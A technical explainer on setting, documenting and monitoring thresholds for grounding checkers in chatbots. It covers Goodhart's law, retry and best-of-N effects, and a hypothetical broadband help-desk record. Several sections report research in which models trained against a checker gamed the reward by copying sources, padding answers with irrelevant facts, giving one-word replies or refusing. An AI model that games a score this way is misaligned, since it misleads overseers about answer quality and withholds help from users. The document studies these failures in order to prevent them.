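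None of the studies described here tested whether marks help readers. The Search Arena result gives reason to doubt that they do, since people who overlook irrelevant citations may also overlook warnings. False alarms would make this worse. On one set of long answers, a leading checker rejected 47% of the supported claims, and at that rate nearly half of the supported sentences would carry a mark. Readers may also assume that unmarked sentences have been verified, but the same checker accepted a third of the unsupported claims.

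Marking therefore suits a doctor editing a draft with the record open better than a customer reading on a phone. For the customer, Worledge and colleagues suggest that the system quote the most important information word for word and write the rest more freely. A reader could then check that information quickly without reading a page of quotations. This too remains a proposal, and it requires a system that can identify the most important information.

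### Different thresholds for different uses

The recommendations by use imply that a general chatbot shouldn't have one threshold for everything. Worledge and colleagues suggest sending a health question to a system that stays close to its sources and a question about birthday party ideas to one that writes freely. Needs can also differ between readers of the same document, such as a doctor and an administrator who want different details from a patient's notes, an example from Kuwahara and colleagues. Each reader can mark the important sentences in the calibration documents and get a threshold that reflects those choices. This needn't be too much work, since 50 labelled documents gave results comparable to 100 in Kuwahara and colleagues' tests.

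Sorting questions by use can itself cause errors. A parent who asks for party ideas for a child with a nut allergy is also asking about health, but a system that classifies the question only as party planning will apply the lenient threshold to the recipe. A team can reduce this risk by testing the sorting step on mixed questions and by applying the strict threshold whenever the question or drafted answer mentions allergies, medicines or doses. The strict threshold will make some harmless answers stiffer than they need to be.

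## What happens when a system is optimised against the score?

A team whose threshold blocks too many answers can lower the threshold or change the system so that more answers pass. The system might retry until a draft passes, or pick the highest-scoring of many drafts. The team might tune the prompt or train the language model to raise the score. Some of the additional answers that pass will be well supported, because well-supported answers tend to score higher. Others will pass for another reason, such as a mistake by the checker, and these tend to become more common the harder the system is optimised for the score.

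### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The remark is better known as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated it and Marilyn Strathern made it popular.

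*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a measure can fail when it is optimised. In the basic case, someone accepts everything that reaches a threshold on an imperfect measure, as a grounding check does.

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary measurement error, so it affects every imperfect measure. If a score is the sum of an answer's quality and a random error, the highest-scoring answers tend to have both high quality and a positive error. When quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an answer that scores two points above average is on average only one point better.

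Extremal Goodhart occurs when very high scores come from unusual cases. A checker may be accurate on ordinary answers, but an answer in which every sentence scores 0.99 may be just a string of quotations or a single safe remark.

Causal Goodhart arises when a team changes something that is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, but selecting for length doesn't make answers more informative.

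Adversarial Goodhart involves somebody with a different goal. For example, a supplier paid for each answer that passes has a reason to write answers that pass, whether or not they help the customer.

### Retrying until a draft passes

Suppose a bank's chatbot gets 100 questions. Ninety are easy, and the bank's documents support 98% of the drafts the chatbot writes for them. The other ten are hard, and the documents support only 20% of the drafts for those. The check passes 85% of supported drafts and 20% of unsupported ones.

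With one attempt at each of 100 questions, the chatbot releases about 79 answers, of which two are unsupported, an error rate of 2.5%. If it keeps the same language model, checker and threshold but writes a new draft whenever one fails, it eventually answers all 100 questions, and the error rate rises to 5.3%.

The extra errors come from the hard questions. A draft for a hard question has a 17% chance of being supported and passing (0.2 × 0.85) and a 16% chance of being unsupported and passing (0.8 × 0.2), so nearly half of the hard answers that pass are unsupported. The check withholds two thirds of the answers to hard questions when the system gets one attempt, but every hard question eventually gets an answer if retries are unlimited.

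| Attempt | Answers released | Unsupported among them | Error rate on this attempt | Error rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 78.6 | 2.0 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| second | 14.5 | 1.1 | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| third | 3.5 | 0.7 | 21% | 4.0% |
| fourth | 1.3 | 0.5 | 37% | 4.4% |
| all later ones | 2.1 | 1.0 | 47% | 5.3% |

The error rate rises with each attempt because most easy questions pass early, so a larger share of the remaining questions are hard. About 10% of first drafts are unsupported, compared with 26% of second drafts and 53% of third drafts. An error bound that the bank calculated from first drafts therefore doesn't hold for a system that retries. The bank would have to calculate the bound from the answers that the system releases after any retries.

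The bank can set a limit on attempts by comparing the harm of releasing a bad answer with the harm of withholding a good one. The second attempt adds 13.4 good answers and 1.1 bad ones, so it is worth making unless releasing a bad answer is more than about 12 times as harmful. This break-even ratio falls to 3.8 for the third attempt and 1.7 for the fourth. A bank that considers releasing a bad answer ten times as harmful should allow two attempts and then withhold the answer.

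The example assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent from one draft to the next. Suppose instead that the checker accepted every unsupported draft on one question in five and rejected every unsupported draft on the other four. The error rate after unlimited retries would then be about 2%, slightly lower than with one attempt. So whether retrying raises the error rate depends on how a real checker's mistakes are distributed.

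### Experiments with imperfect checks

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied retries by having language models write solutions to short programming tasks. Each benchmark's standard tests served as the checker, and a larger set of tests then showed which accepted programs were wrong. For example, one task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also cut off their decimals, but it passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers.

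For each model in the main comparison, the researchers drew 200 programs per task and tried different limits on the number of attempts. They assigned a value of 1 to a correct program and a penalty to a wrong one. When the penalty was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even though the researchers did not penalise extra computing. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was not to use the model at all.

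The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, for the same reason as in the bank's case. Most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model, and the easy ones passed first. The rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and gradual for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

Their mathematical model also divides tasks into easy and hard. With values measured for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, and Llama solves easy tasks 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values imply that 16% of accepted programs are wrong with one attempt and 28% with unlimited attempts.

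Retries also can't turn a weak model into a strong one. However many programs a model writes, its accuracy can't exceed the share of correct programs among those that pass, and this limit was lower for weaker models. Several could not have matched GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt with any number of retries. A bank that switches to a cheaper language model and relies on the check to make up the difference faces the same limit. The wrong programs that passed were also worse in other respects, such as following instructions about naming and comments.

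### Picking the best of many drafts

A system can also write *N* drafts and release the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-*N*. If the checker returns only pass or fail, this gives the same error rate as allowing up to *N* attempts. With a graded score, the system can also choose between drafts that would all pass, but picking the highest score favours the drafts that the checker overrates most.

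Suppose one draft in 100 copies the source but changes one figure, and the checker scores such drafts above all others. A chatbot that writes one draft releases a wrong figure 1% of the time. If it releases the highest-scoring of five drafts, the rate rises to 5%, and with 100 drafts it rises to 63%.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured this effect on reasoning questions. A small Llama model wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model, trained to rate answers, picked one. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Reward models make different mistakes from grounding checkers, so these figures don't show how many answers it would take before selecting by a grounding score began to give worse results.

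*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) explains mathematically when selecting harder for a high score does damage. The effect is very weak if the score's errors follow a normal distribution. But if extreme errors are more common than extreme differences in quality, score and quality become negatively correlated among the top-scoring cases. The drafts with a changed figure are rare cases of such extreme errors.

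To counter the fall in accuracy, Yu and colleagues subtracted a penalty for unusual answers. They trained a small network to predict how the reward model represents typical answers internally. The network predicts less accurately for unusual answers, so the size of its error sets the penalty. With 512 answers to choose from, the penalty raised accuracy on the school problems from 71.5% to 81.1%. But choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model gave 80.3%. On the varied reasoning tasks, typicality alone gave 22.1%, compared with 11.0% when it was combined with the reward model's score. The penalty therefore worked largely by reducing the influence of a poor score, and a team with a poor grounding checker would do better to replace it.

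### Choosing a prompt by its pass rate

Tuning the prompt affects every answer the system writes. A team might try 20 prompts on 100 test questions and keep the one with the highest pass rate. Even if all 20 had a true pass rate of 80%, the best would score about 87% by luck. The team therefore needs to test the winning prompt on new questions, as it would a newly chosen threshold.

The winning prompt may have changed the kind of answer the system gives, and testing on fresh questions won't reveal this. An instruction to quote the documents word for word, write only one sentence, or decline doubtful questions can raise the pass rate on any set of questions. Readers may dislike the result, since heavily quoted answers are often wordy and leave out the conclusion. A prompt is short enough that somebody can read it and notice such an instruction. If a team trains the model itself, the change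 shows only in the answers.

### Training a model to be supported

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B scored at 0.5 or more. The training method, GRPO, had the model write eight answers to each question and made those with above-average rewards more likely.

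Pham and colleagues count a sentence as copied if at least half its words belong to runs of five or more words taken unchanged from the passages. They call every other sentence authored. Let *ρ* be the share of an answer's sentences that are copied, *s_c* the share of copied sentences that have support, and *s_a* the share of authored sentences that have support. The reward *R* is the average of the two, weighted by how many sentences there are of each kind, *ρs_c* + (1 − *ρ*)*s_a*. Rearranged, this is

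*R* = *s_a* + *ρ*(*s_c* − *s_a*).

The first term is the reliability of the sentences the model writes itself. The second is a bonus for copying, which is positive whenever copied sentences are supported more often than authored ones, as they nearly always are. In human labels on RAGTruth, 12.2% of authored sentences lacked support, against 1.9% of copied ones. At those rates, a model that copies a fifth of its sentences gets a reward of 0.90, and one that copies nine tenths gets 0.97, although the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable.

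The table shows the results of training Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, and testing it on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions. An empty sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match measures how many of the expected short answers appear in the text.

| Training | Score | Words copied | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
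|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO alone | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with a copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |

GRPO alone brought the score close to its maximum, but the answers became much less useful. The share of words the model copied nearly doubled, and its answers shrank to about a fifth of their former length. The training would appear to have succeeded if it were judged by a threshold of 0.9 on the average score.

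### Why two penalties moved the problem

A KL penalty, one of the two usual remedies, lowers the reward as the model's word choices move away from the original model's. With this penalty, copying stayed at its old level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and less informative.

The copy penalty subtracts an amount proportional to the share of copied words. Pham and colleagues set it equal to the gap *s_c* − *s_a*, so that by the identity a copied sentence should earn no more reward than an authored one. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the model then declined almost two thirds of the questions. A refusal or an empty sentence contains little copied text and little that the checker can reject. Neither penalty made it advantageous to write substantial authored sentences, so the model learned other easy ways to get a high reward. Across four models and five datasets, the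 two penalties led to more copying, more refusals, emptier sentences or much shorter answers in about nine cases out of ten.

GRPO adds to the problem because it gives every sentence in an answer the same credit. In the original models' answers, it would have made 72.0% of the copied sentences it affected more likely, compared with 75.5% of the authored sentences that had both content and support. It would therefore have favoured writing over copying only very weakly.

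### Crediting only what the model writes

Pham and colleagues propose authored-sentence credit, which changes both the reward and the comparison. A sentence gets no credit if it is copied. It also gets none if the checker accepts it with only the question as evidence, because it then adds nothing. The remaining sentences get credit according to the checker's score *p*:

credit = 1 − ln *p* / ln 0.5 for *p* above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

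A sentence that scores 0.7 earns 0.49 credit, a score of 0.9 earns 0.85, and a score of 1 earns full credit. The method then compares each sentence's credit with the average across the eight answers' sentences. It makes sentences with above-average credit more likely and the rest less likely.

In one of the paper's examples, an answer contains a copied sentence, an empty one and an authored one with support. The answer gets the full ordinary reward, so GRPO makes all three sentences more likely. The new method makes only the authored sentence more likely. More generally, it never makes a sentence that fails any of the tests more likely, because that sentence has the lowest credit possible in the group.

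The method improved answers in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. At the median, the error rate among authored sentences fell by 38%, as measured by a judge model not used in training. The number of supported authored sentences rose by 46%, as measured by another checker also not used in training. Averaged over the five datasets, Qwen3.5-9B's refusal rate fell from 4.9% to 0.2%, and its answers grew from 97 words to 109. On ASQA, exact match changed by no more than one point.

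Human annotators also found improvement. On 250 questions that ask for long explanations, they judged 24.8% of a trained Llama model's sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% before training. They preferred the trained model's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original model's in 12, and the rest were ties. That difference is small enough to be chance.

Averaged over the 20 combinations, GRPO with a KL penalty had a higher grounding score (92.7) than authored-sentence credit (90.6). A team choosing between the two by score would have picked GRPO with a KL penalty, even though two judge models preferred the untrained model's answers to the answers from that method.

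The method still depends on the checker, so a false sentence in the model's own words earns credit if the checker accepts it. The copy test detects only matching words, so a close paraphrase counts as the model's own. The trained models also refuse less often when the passages don't contain the answer, and the judge preferred the original model's refusals in these cases, as a bank might well do too. The experiments tested models of up to nine billion parameters and used only one training run for each competing method. The ordinary reward already encourages exact quotations where readers want them.

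### Padding an answer with true facts

A model that answers from memory has no passages to copy, but it can raise its score by changing the subject. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, using VeriScore to check its claims against web search results. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment answered that he was an immigration attorney, then added a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

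Their final reward for an answer with *T* claims, *F* of them supported, is

*F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μJ*,

where *J* is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 if it doesn't. The first term is close to the share of supported claims. Adding 1 to the denominator discourages very short answers, since one correct claim earns 0.5 and ten earn 0.91. The second term rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. The weights *λ* and *μ* set how much the last two count.

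The next table shows averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the answer to the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
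| all three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

When Chen and colleagues rewarded the model for precision and detail, it made more supported claims and fewer unsupported ones, but its answers lost almost two in three comparisons. They found that the model had added general statements with little bearing on the question. When they replaced the detail reward with a relevance reward, the win rate rose above 50% and precision stayed far above that of the original model. When they added the detail reward back with a larger weight, the model padded its answers again.

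The experiment used a weaker judge in training than in the final test, so the model hadn't simply learned to produce what GPT-4o scores highly. But training and testing both used forms of VeriScore, and no person checked the results. The relevance reward clearly countered padding in this experiment, but the size of the gain in factual accuracy needs independent confirmation.

### Five methods put to the same test

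Amatya and colleagues compared this method with four others in a shared test and found almost no significant gains. They also repeated each method in its original set-up, but did not fully reproduce the results of any of them. When they repeated Chen and colleagues' method this way, the share of supported claims rose from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on general factual requests, but the number of supported claims fell.

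This doesn't refute the original result, because the reproduction used a tenth of the training steps and trained only a small set of added parameters. Each method was also trained only once in the shared test, so chance may explain some of the differences. The study does show that a team with a smaller budget can't count on the published gains.

The study shows more clearly how the methods raised their scores. KnowRL gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, along with rewards for format and sound reasoning. On the points alone, if a model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns 2*p* − (1 − *p*) on average, which exceeds the 1 point for declining only when *p* is above two thirds. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the original Llama model was right on only 18% of the questions it attempted, so declining would nearly always earn more.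 Some of the reproduction's KnowRL runs collapsed into refusing. The published KnowRL model declined most SimpleQA questions, and its reported score rose because the measure excluded refusals.

A method called FLAME showed the same effect on a smaller scale. In the shared test, it declined more SimpleQA questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 18.1% to 21.5%, but its share of right answers among all questions fell from 3.4% to 3.2%.

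Another method, FAITH, trained a model to give short answers, because its reward accepted any reply that appeared in the reference answer, which favours one-word replies. When asked for biographies, the trained model made an average of 0.4 supported claims per answer, against 12 for the original model, but still had the highest precision of all six models.

In Amatya and colleagues' version of Chen and colleagues' method, the reward rose with the number of supported but irrelevant claims even when it included the relevance term, because that term contributed too little to offset the others. A term added to prevent this kind of gaming therefore needs enough weight to outweigh what the model can gain by ignoring it.

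### Checkers kept out of training

The simplest defence is a second checker that is not used in training or selection. It can expose answers that exploit a quirk of the first checker. If two checkers each accept 20% of unsupported drafts and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of those drafts pass both, but the figure stays at 20% if they make the same mistakes. The five checkers in Godbole and Jia's tests all relied on wording shared with the source, so a second checker may well have the same weakness.

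A second checker also can't detect copying, because copied sentences usually have support. In Pham and colleagues' study, the two held-out checkers and the human raters all rated copied sentences as better supported almost everywhere. A second checker misses brevity and refusals for the same reason. It stops being independent once the team uses it to choose between prompts or models, because the system is then being optimised against it too.

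### Measures that should not get worse

A counter-metric is a measure that a team watches for damage while it tries to raise another. Pham and colleagues raised an alarm if copying, empty sentences or refusals rose by more than three percentage points, or if answers fell below 85% of their original length. Their results show why a team needs several measures. GRPO alone reduced refusals and empty sentences, so only copying, length and exact match showed the damage. With the copy penalty, the copying figure was excellent, but the model refused most questions.

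Counter-metrics catch only the problems somebody thought to measure. They also work better as limits than as extra terms in the reward. The copy penalty turned a useful warning sign into a training target, and the model met that target by refusing to answer. If breaching a limit stops the training or rejects the new version, the model can't make up for the breach with a higher score elsewhere. But if a team tries many versions until one stays within every limit, that version may have passed partly by luck.

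### Requiring an answer to be eligible

An eligibility rule is a test that an answer must pass before it can receive a grounding score. In FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, models answer requests using a long document. Judge models first check whether each response adequately addresses the request. A response that doesn't counts as a failure, even if the document supports every word of it.

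An eligibility rule works differently from adding relevance to a reward. Under Chen and colleagues' formula, with a weight of 0.1 on relevance and none on detail, a relevant answer with 9 supported claims out of 14 gets 0.6 for precision and 0.1 for relevance. Adding 20 true but irrelevant claims raises the precision term to 0.83, so padding increases the total reward even if the answer loses the 0.1 for relevance. Under an eligibility rule, an answer that the judge finds irrelevant fails whatever its precision.

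The rule is a good defence against refusals, one-word replies and changes of subject, but it is weaker against copying, because a copied passage may address the request. It also depends on a judge that can make mistakes, and a system that trains on the judge's verdicts will learn to exploit those mistakes. A chatbot needs an exception for questions that its documents don't answer, since declining is then the right response. Somebody has to label those questions, or the system can go back to earning credit by declining.

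### What people can still catch

Human audits are the hardest of these defences to exploit, provided that nobody trains the system on the auditors' verdicts. An auditor can object to an answer about immigration law when the question was about a person, even without a measure of padding. Auditors can also discover new shortcuts, and the team can then write counter-metrics for them.

However, audits are slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of $4 to verify one long answer, which is why their study has no human check. At that price, verifying 500 answers costs $2,000, which a bank can afford before it releases a new version but not after every training step. Auditors also need the sources and enough time, because a fluent answer with one changed figure can mislead people as well as automated checkers.

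A team can find more unsupported answers in an audit by checking those that took the most attempts to pass. In the bank's example with unlimited retries, an auditor who reads 100 released answers at random will find about five unsupported ones, compared with about 32 if all 100 passed only on the third attempt or later. To select answers this way, the team needs the system to record how many attempts each one took.

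## How is a threshold documented, monitored and revised?

A team has to write down several facts at the time, including the number of attempts behind an answer, because nobody can reconstruct them later. A threshold of 0.75 in a settings file doesn't show which errors the team was willing to accept, which version of the checker produced the scores, or what kind of answers the team tested. Someone who inherits the system a year later can't tell whether 0.75 is still right and will probably leave it unchanged.

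### A record for a help-desk assistant

The record below is for a hypothetical assistant that answers customers' questions using a broadband company's help articles. The team labelled 1,600 answers, used half of them to choose the threshold and measured the error rates on the other half, which contained 120 bad answers and 680 good ones.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Customers' questions about routers, outages and bills, in English |
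| Acceptance standard | An answer is good if the help articles support every instruction, price and date in it. At most 4% of released answers may be bad. |
| Language model and sources | Model L, version 5; 410 help articles as they stood on 1 May 2026 |
| Checker | Checker K, version 2.3 |
| Claim unit and aggregation | Sentence; the lowest-scoring sentence decides |
| Threshold and action | 0.75; below it, an employee takes over. No retries. |
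| Calibration set | 1,600 random answers from 4 to 29 May 2026, labelled without sight of the scores |
| False acceptance rate | 12 of 120, or 10% (95% interval: 6% to 17%) |
| False rejection rate | 136 of 680, or 20% (17% to 23%) |
| Error rate among released answers | 12 of 556, or 2.2% (1.2% to 3.7%) |
| Assumed costs | Releasing a bad answer is 8 times as harmful as withholding a good one |
| Decided by | Head of customer service, advised by six employees and four customers, 15 June 2026 |
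| Known gaps | Only 11 answers about business contracts; the check can't detect a missing warning |
| Review | When the model, prompt, checker or price list changes; after a confirmed alarm; otherwise by 15 December 2026 |

The team needs to write down the acceptance standard so that labellers apply the same rule in December as in May. If an article gives a price of £29.99 and the answer gives "about £30", two people may disagree about whether the article supports it. Once they agree, they should add their decision to the record. Otherwise the next labeller may decide differently, and the error rate will seem to change even though the assistant hasn't.

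The checker, claim unit and aggregation rule define the score. If the team scored each answer by the average of its sentences instead of by its lowest-scoring sentence, a threshold of 0.75 would become much more lenient, even though the number in the settings file stayed the same.

The counts behind each error rate let other people check the intervals and pool the results with later ones. They also need both error rates and the base rate, here 15%, to work out how many bad answers would get through if the language model got worse.

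A written record of the cost ratio is useful when circumstances change. Suppose the company cuts its help-desk staff, so that customers wait an hour for an employee instead of five minutes. Withholding a good answer now does more harm, so the ratio might fall from 8 to 4, which could justify a lower threshold. Without a record of the old ratio, the company couldn't show that it had a reason for the change.

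Staff also need to know who chose the threshold, because that person or a successor has to approve any change. The list of gaps shows where the error rates don't apply. Even if all 11 answers about business contracts were good, the true error rate on such questions could be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence.

### What existing norms require

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known template for documenting a model, a document of one or two pages meant to accompany every released model. Under "decision thresholds", the developer states which thresholds the model uses and why. Ideally, a digital card also has a slider that shows the error rates at other thresholds. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that developers list every type of error and explain which ones they tried hardest to avoid, because people's interests differ. In their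 example, the operators of a surveillance system want it to miss few people, while the people under surveillance want few false matches.

Their own sample cards show how easily the threshold gets lost. The card for a smile detector reports its results at a threshold of 0.5 and notes that all four types of error rate lie between 4% and 14% there. The card for a classifier of toxic comments gives no threshold, because it reports a measure that covers all thresholds at once. A website that planned to hide comments above a certain score couldn't learn from the card how many harmless comments it would hide. (The card does warn against fully automated moderation.)

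The template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) still has a field for thresholds, the reasons for them and any supporting evidence. But a model card describes a model that many products may share. The maker of a checker can't know a broadband company's help articles or how a wrong answer would harm its customers, so the company also needs its own record.

Educational testing has stricter rules, set out in the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. *Norms and Standardized Scores*, a set of course slides, reproduces the main ones. Standard 5.21 requires clear documentation of the reasons for a cut score and the procedure used to set it. Under Standard 5.23, sound data relating test performance to the relevant criteria should inform the cut score where feasible. For the help desk, such data could show whether customers who receive answers just above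 the threshold get their routers working.

The commentary on Standard 5.21 also calls for details of how the organisers chose and trained the panel, how far its members disagreed, and, where feasible, how much the cut score would vary if a comparable panel repeated the exercise. The help-desk record lacks an estimate of that variation. A company could make a rough one by splitting its panel in two and comparing the results. These rules may change, since AERA and NCME, two of the American associations behind the *Standards*, have been consulting their members on a revision.

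Guidance written for AI is newer and leaves more open. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a draft on automated tests of language models in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and sought comments on it until 31 March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices as voluntary. Another NIST publication addresses the uncertainty of test results. It analyses 22 language models on three benchmarks, using a statistical model that separates the sources of variation and estimates each question's difficulty. This helps an organisation put a realistic interval around an error rate, but the organisation still has to decide which rate is acceptable.

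NAAIMES (2026), an international network of public AI institutes, explicitly leaves the interpretation of results out of its best-practice document on evaluations. This is sensible, because an institute that advises every country can't choose a hospital's error rate. But a team can therefore follow the document faithfully and still have no reason for its threshold.

NIST (2026) mostly lists what is missing from the monitoring of AI systems after release. The report draws on three workshops and a literature review, and describes repeated calls for guidance on methods such as field studies and incident tracking. In announcing the report, NIST called monitoring crucial because AI systems can behave unpredictably.

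The EU's AI Act goes further because it is law. Article 9(8) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand and suited to the system's purpose. The Act sets no values, so a provider could comply with a lenient threshold if it could defend it, but not with one it chose after seeing the test results so that its system would pass.

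The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that an amending law has postponed providers' duties under the Act for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. A broadband help desk would probably not count as high-risk, but it could adopt the same rule with almost no extra effort by dating its record before the final test.

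### How a threshold becomes stale

A threshold can become wrong even if its value stays the same, because its recorded error rates depend on things that other people change. The kind of change determines how much of the old evidence the team can reuse.

| What changes | What can shift | What the team can do with its labelled answers |
|---|---|---|
| checker | every score | score the same answers again and compare the decisions |
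| language model or prompt | how many errors there are, and of what kind | very little; it needs labels for new answers |
| users | the subjects and wording of the questions | use those that resemble the new questions |
| sources | which claims have support | judge them again where the articles have changed |

Replacing the checker takes the least work to test, because the answers and their labels stay valid. A change of sources can be the most misleading, because it can make old labels wrong. If the company raises a fee in July, an answer that labellers rightly marked good in May becomes bad, and a team that reuses the May labels will count the checker's correct rejection of it as an error.

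A model can change a lot between versions. Mitchell and colleagues report that the first version of the toxicity classifier performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the fifth performed much more evenly across such terms. A website that had raised its threshold to protect harmless comments from the first version would have needed to retest that threshold with the fifth, since the higher setting might now let abuse through for no benefit. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a new model card with every release.

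Switching between the Classic and Standard tiers of Amazon's grounding check can accidentally change which responses a threshold accepts, and AWS advises customers to retest their thresholds when they switch. According to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, the Standard tier gives more consistent scores to responses that express the same meaning in different words. AWS publishes no formula for converting scores between tiers, and none could work for every response, because only the Classic tier lowers a response's score for reasonable inferences.

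The accident can happen when someone updates the settings through Amazon's programming interface, because an update replaces the whole configuration. If the request omits the tier, Bedrock resets it to Classic. An engineer who wants only to raise the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 can therefore change the scoring method without noticing. Answers that draw a sensible conclusion from the help articles may then start to fail, and the engineer will naturally blame the new threshold. The opposite mistake is easier to notice, because requesting the Standard tier in a region that doesn't offer it produces an error message.

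The team can catch a silent reset by having software compare the live settings with the record every day. When the team changes tiers on purpose, it can send its labelled answers through Amazon's ApplyGuardrail function, which checks existing text without having a language model write anything. It can also run the new tier alongside the old one, with the new tier reporting results but not blocking anything. The team then needs to read only the answers on which the two tiers disagree.

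Some changes happen without notice, such as when customers start asking about a new product or a colleague starts tuning the prompt to raise the pass rate. The fixed review date in the record is meant to catch these changes, but bad answers could go out for up to six months before then, so the team also needs to check a sample of answers regularly.

### Fifty answers a week

Suppose the help desk picks 50 released answers at random each week, has people label them, and raises an alarm if two or more are bad. If *e* is the true error rate among released answers, the chance of an alarm is

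1 − (1 − *e*)⁵⁰ − 50*e*(1 − *e*)⁴⁹.

The second term is the chance of finding no bad answers, and the third is the chance of finding exactly one. The table gives the result for this rule and for two stricter requirements.

| True error rate | Alarm at 2 or more | Alarm at 3 or more | Alarm at 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 26% | 8% | 2% |
| 4% | 60% | 32% | 14% |
| 8% | 92% | 77% | 57% |

If two bad answers trigger an alarm, the team will almost certainly notice within a fortnight if the error rate jumps to 8%. But it will also get about 14 false alarms a year while the rate stays at 2%, which is close to what it measured in May. Raising the threshold after each false alarm would block more and more good answers because of chance variation, while learning to ignore alarms would mean missing a real increase in errors. Waiting for four bad answers removes most of the false alarms but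 misses an 8% error rate in more than four weeks out of ten.

A second sample gives a better balance between false alarms and missed problems. After an alarm, the team labels 150 more answers from the same week and acts only if at least seven of those are bad. That happens 3% of the time when the true rate of bad answers is 2%, and 96% of the time when it is 8%. Together, the two steps produce a false alarm less than once in two years, on average, and still detect an 8% rate in 88% of weeks. When nothing is wrong, the team labels about 40 extra answers in an average week.

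A slow rise in the rate of bad answers is harder to detect. At 4%, the limit in the record, the two-step plan confirms an alarm in only about a quarter of weeks. The team can also count bad answers over eight weeks, which needs no further labels because the team already checks 400 answers in the regular sample over that time. If it investigates whenever 14 or more of these are bad, it will do so about 3% of the time when the true rate is 2%, and about 73% of the time when it is 4%.

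All these figures require random selection. Complaints help find individual errors, but customers complain about answers they can see are wrong. A customer who breaks a working connection by following a plausible but wrong instruction may blame the router rather than the answer.

Labellers' standards can drift as well. Each month, the team can add ten answers from the May calibration set to the sample without telling the labellers. If labellers now accept an answer they rejected in May, and the article hasn't changed, any apparent improvement in the assistant may come from more lenient labelling.

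### Reading what the check blocked

A team that samples only released answers can't calculate either of the checker's error rates, because both depend on how many blocked answers were good and how many were bad.

The share of answers that the check blocks takes no extra work to measure, but a rise in it can have more than one cause. In the May data, the check blocked 31% of answers. The next table shows two changes that would each raise this share to about 48%. In one, a new version of the checker doubles the false rejection rate. In the other, the checker stays the same, but the share of bad drafts rises from 15% to 40%.

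| Situation | Answers blocked | Good answers in a sample of 50 blocked ones | Error rate among released answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| as in May | 31% | 28 | 2.2% |
| stricter checker | 48% | 36 | 2.9% |
| worse language model | 48% | 12 or 13 | 7.7% |

A manager who sees only the share of blocked answers can't tell a stricter checker from a worse model. If the checker is stricter, the team should probably lower the threshold. If the model is worse, the team should keep the threshold or raise it while it repairs the model. The team can quickly tell which has happened by reviewing a sample of blocked answers. Without that sample, the company could withhold twice as many good answers as before while its weekly sample of released answers looked almost normal.

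This works only if the system stores blocked drafts. In the help-desk case, more than half of these drafts were good even in May, so by sampling them the team also regularly finds sentences that its checker misjudges.

SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of programming skill, had a similar fault. It gives language models problems from real software projects and runs tests on their code to decide whether to accept it. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

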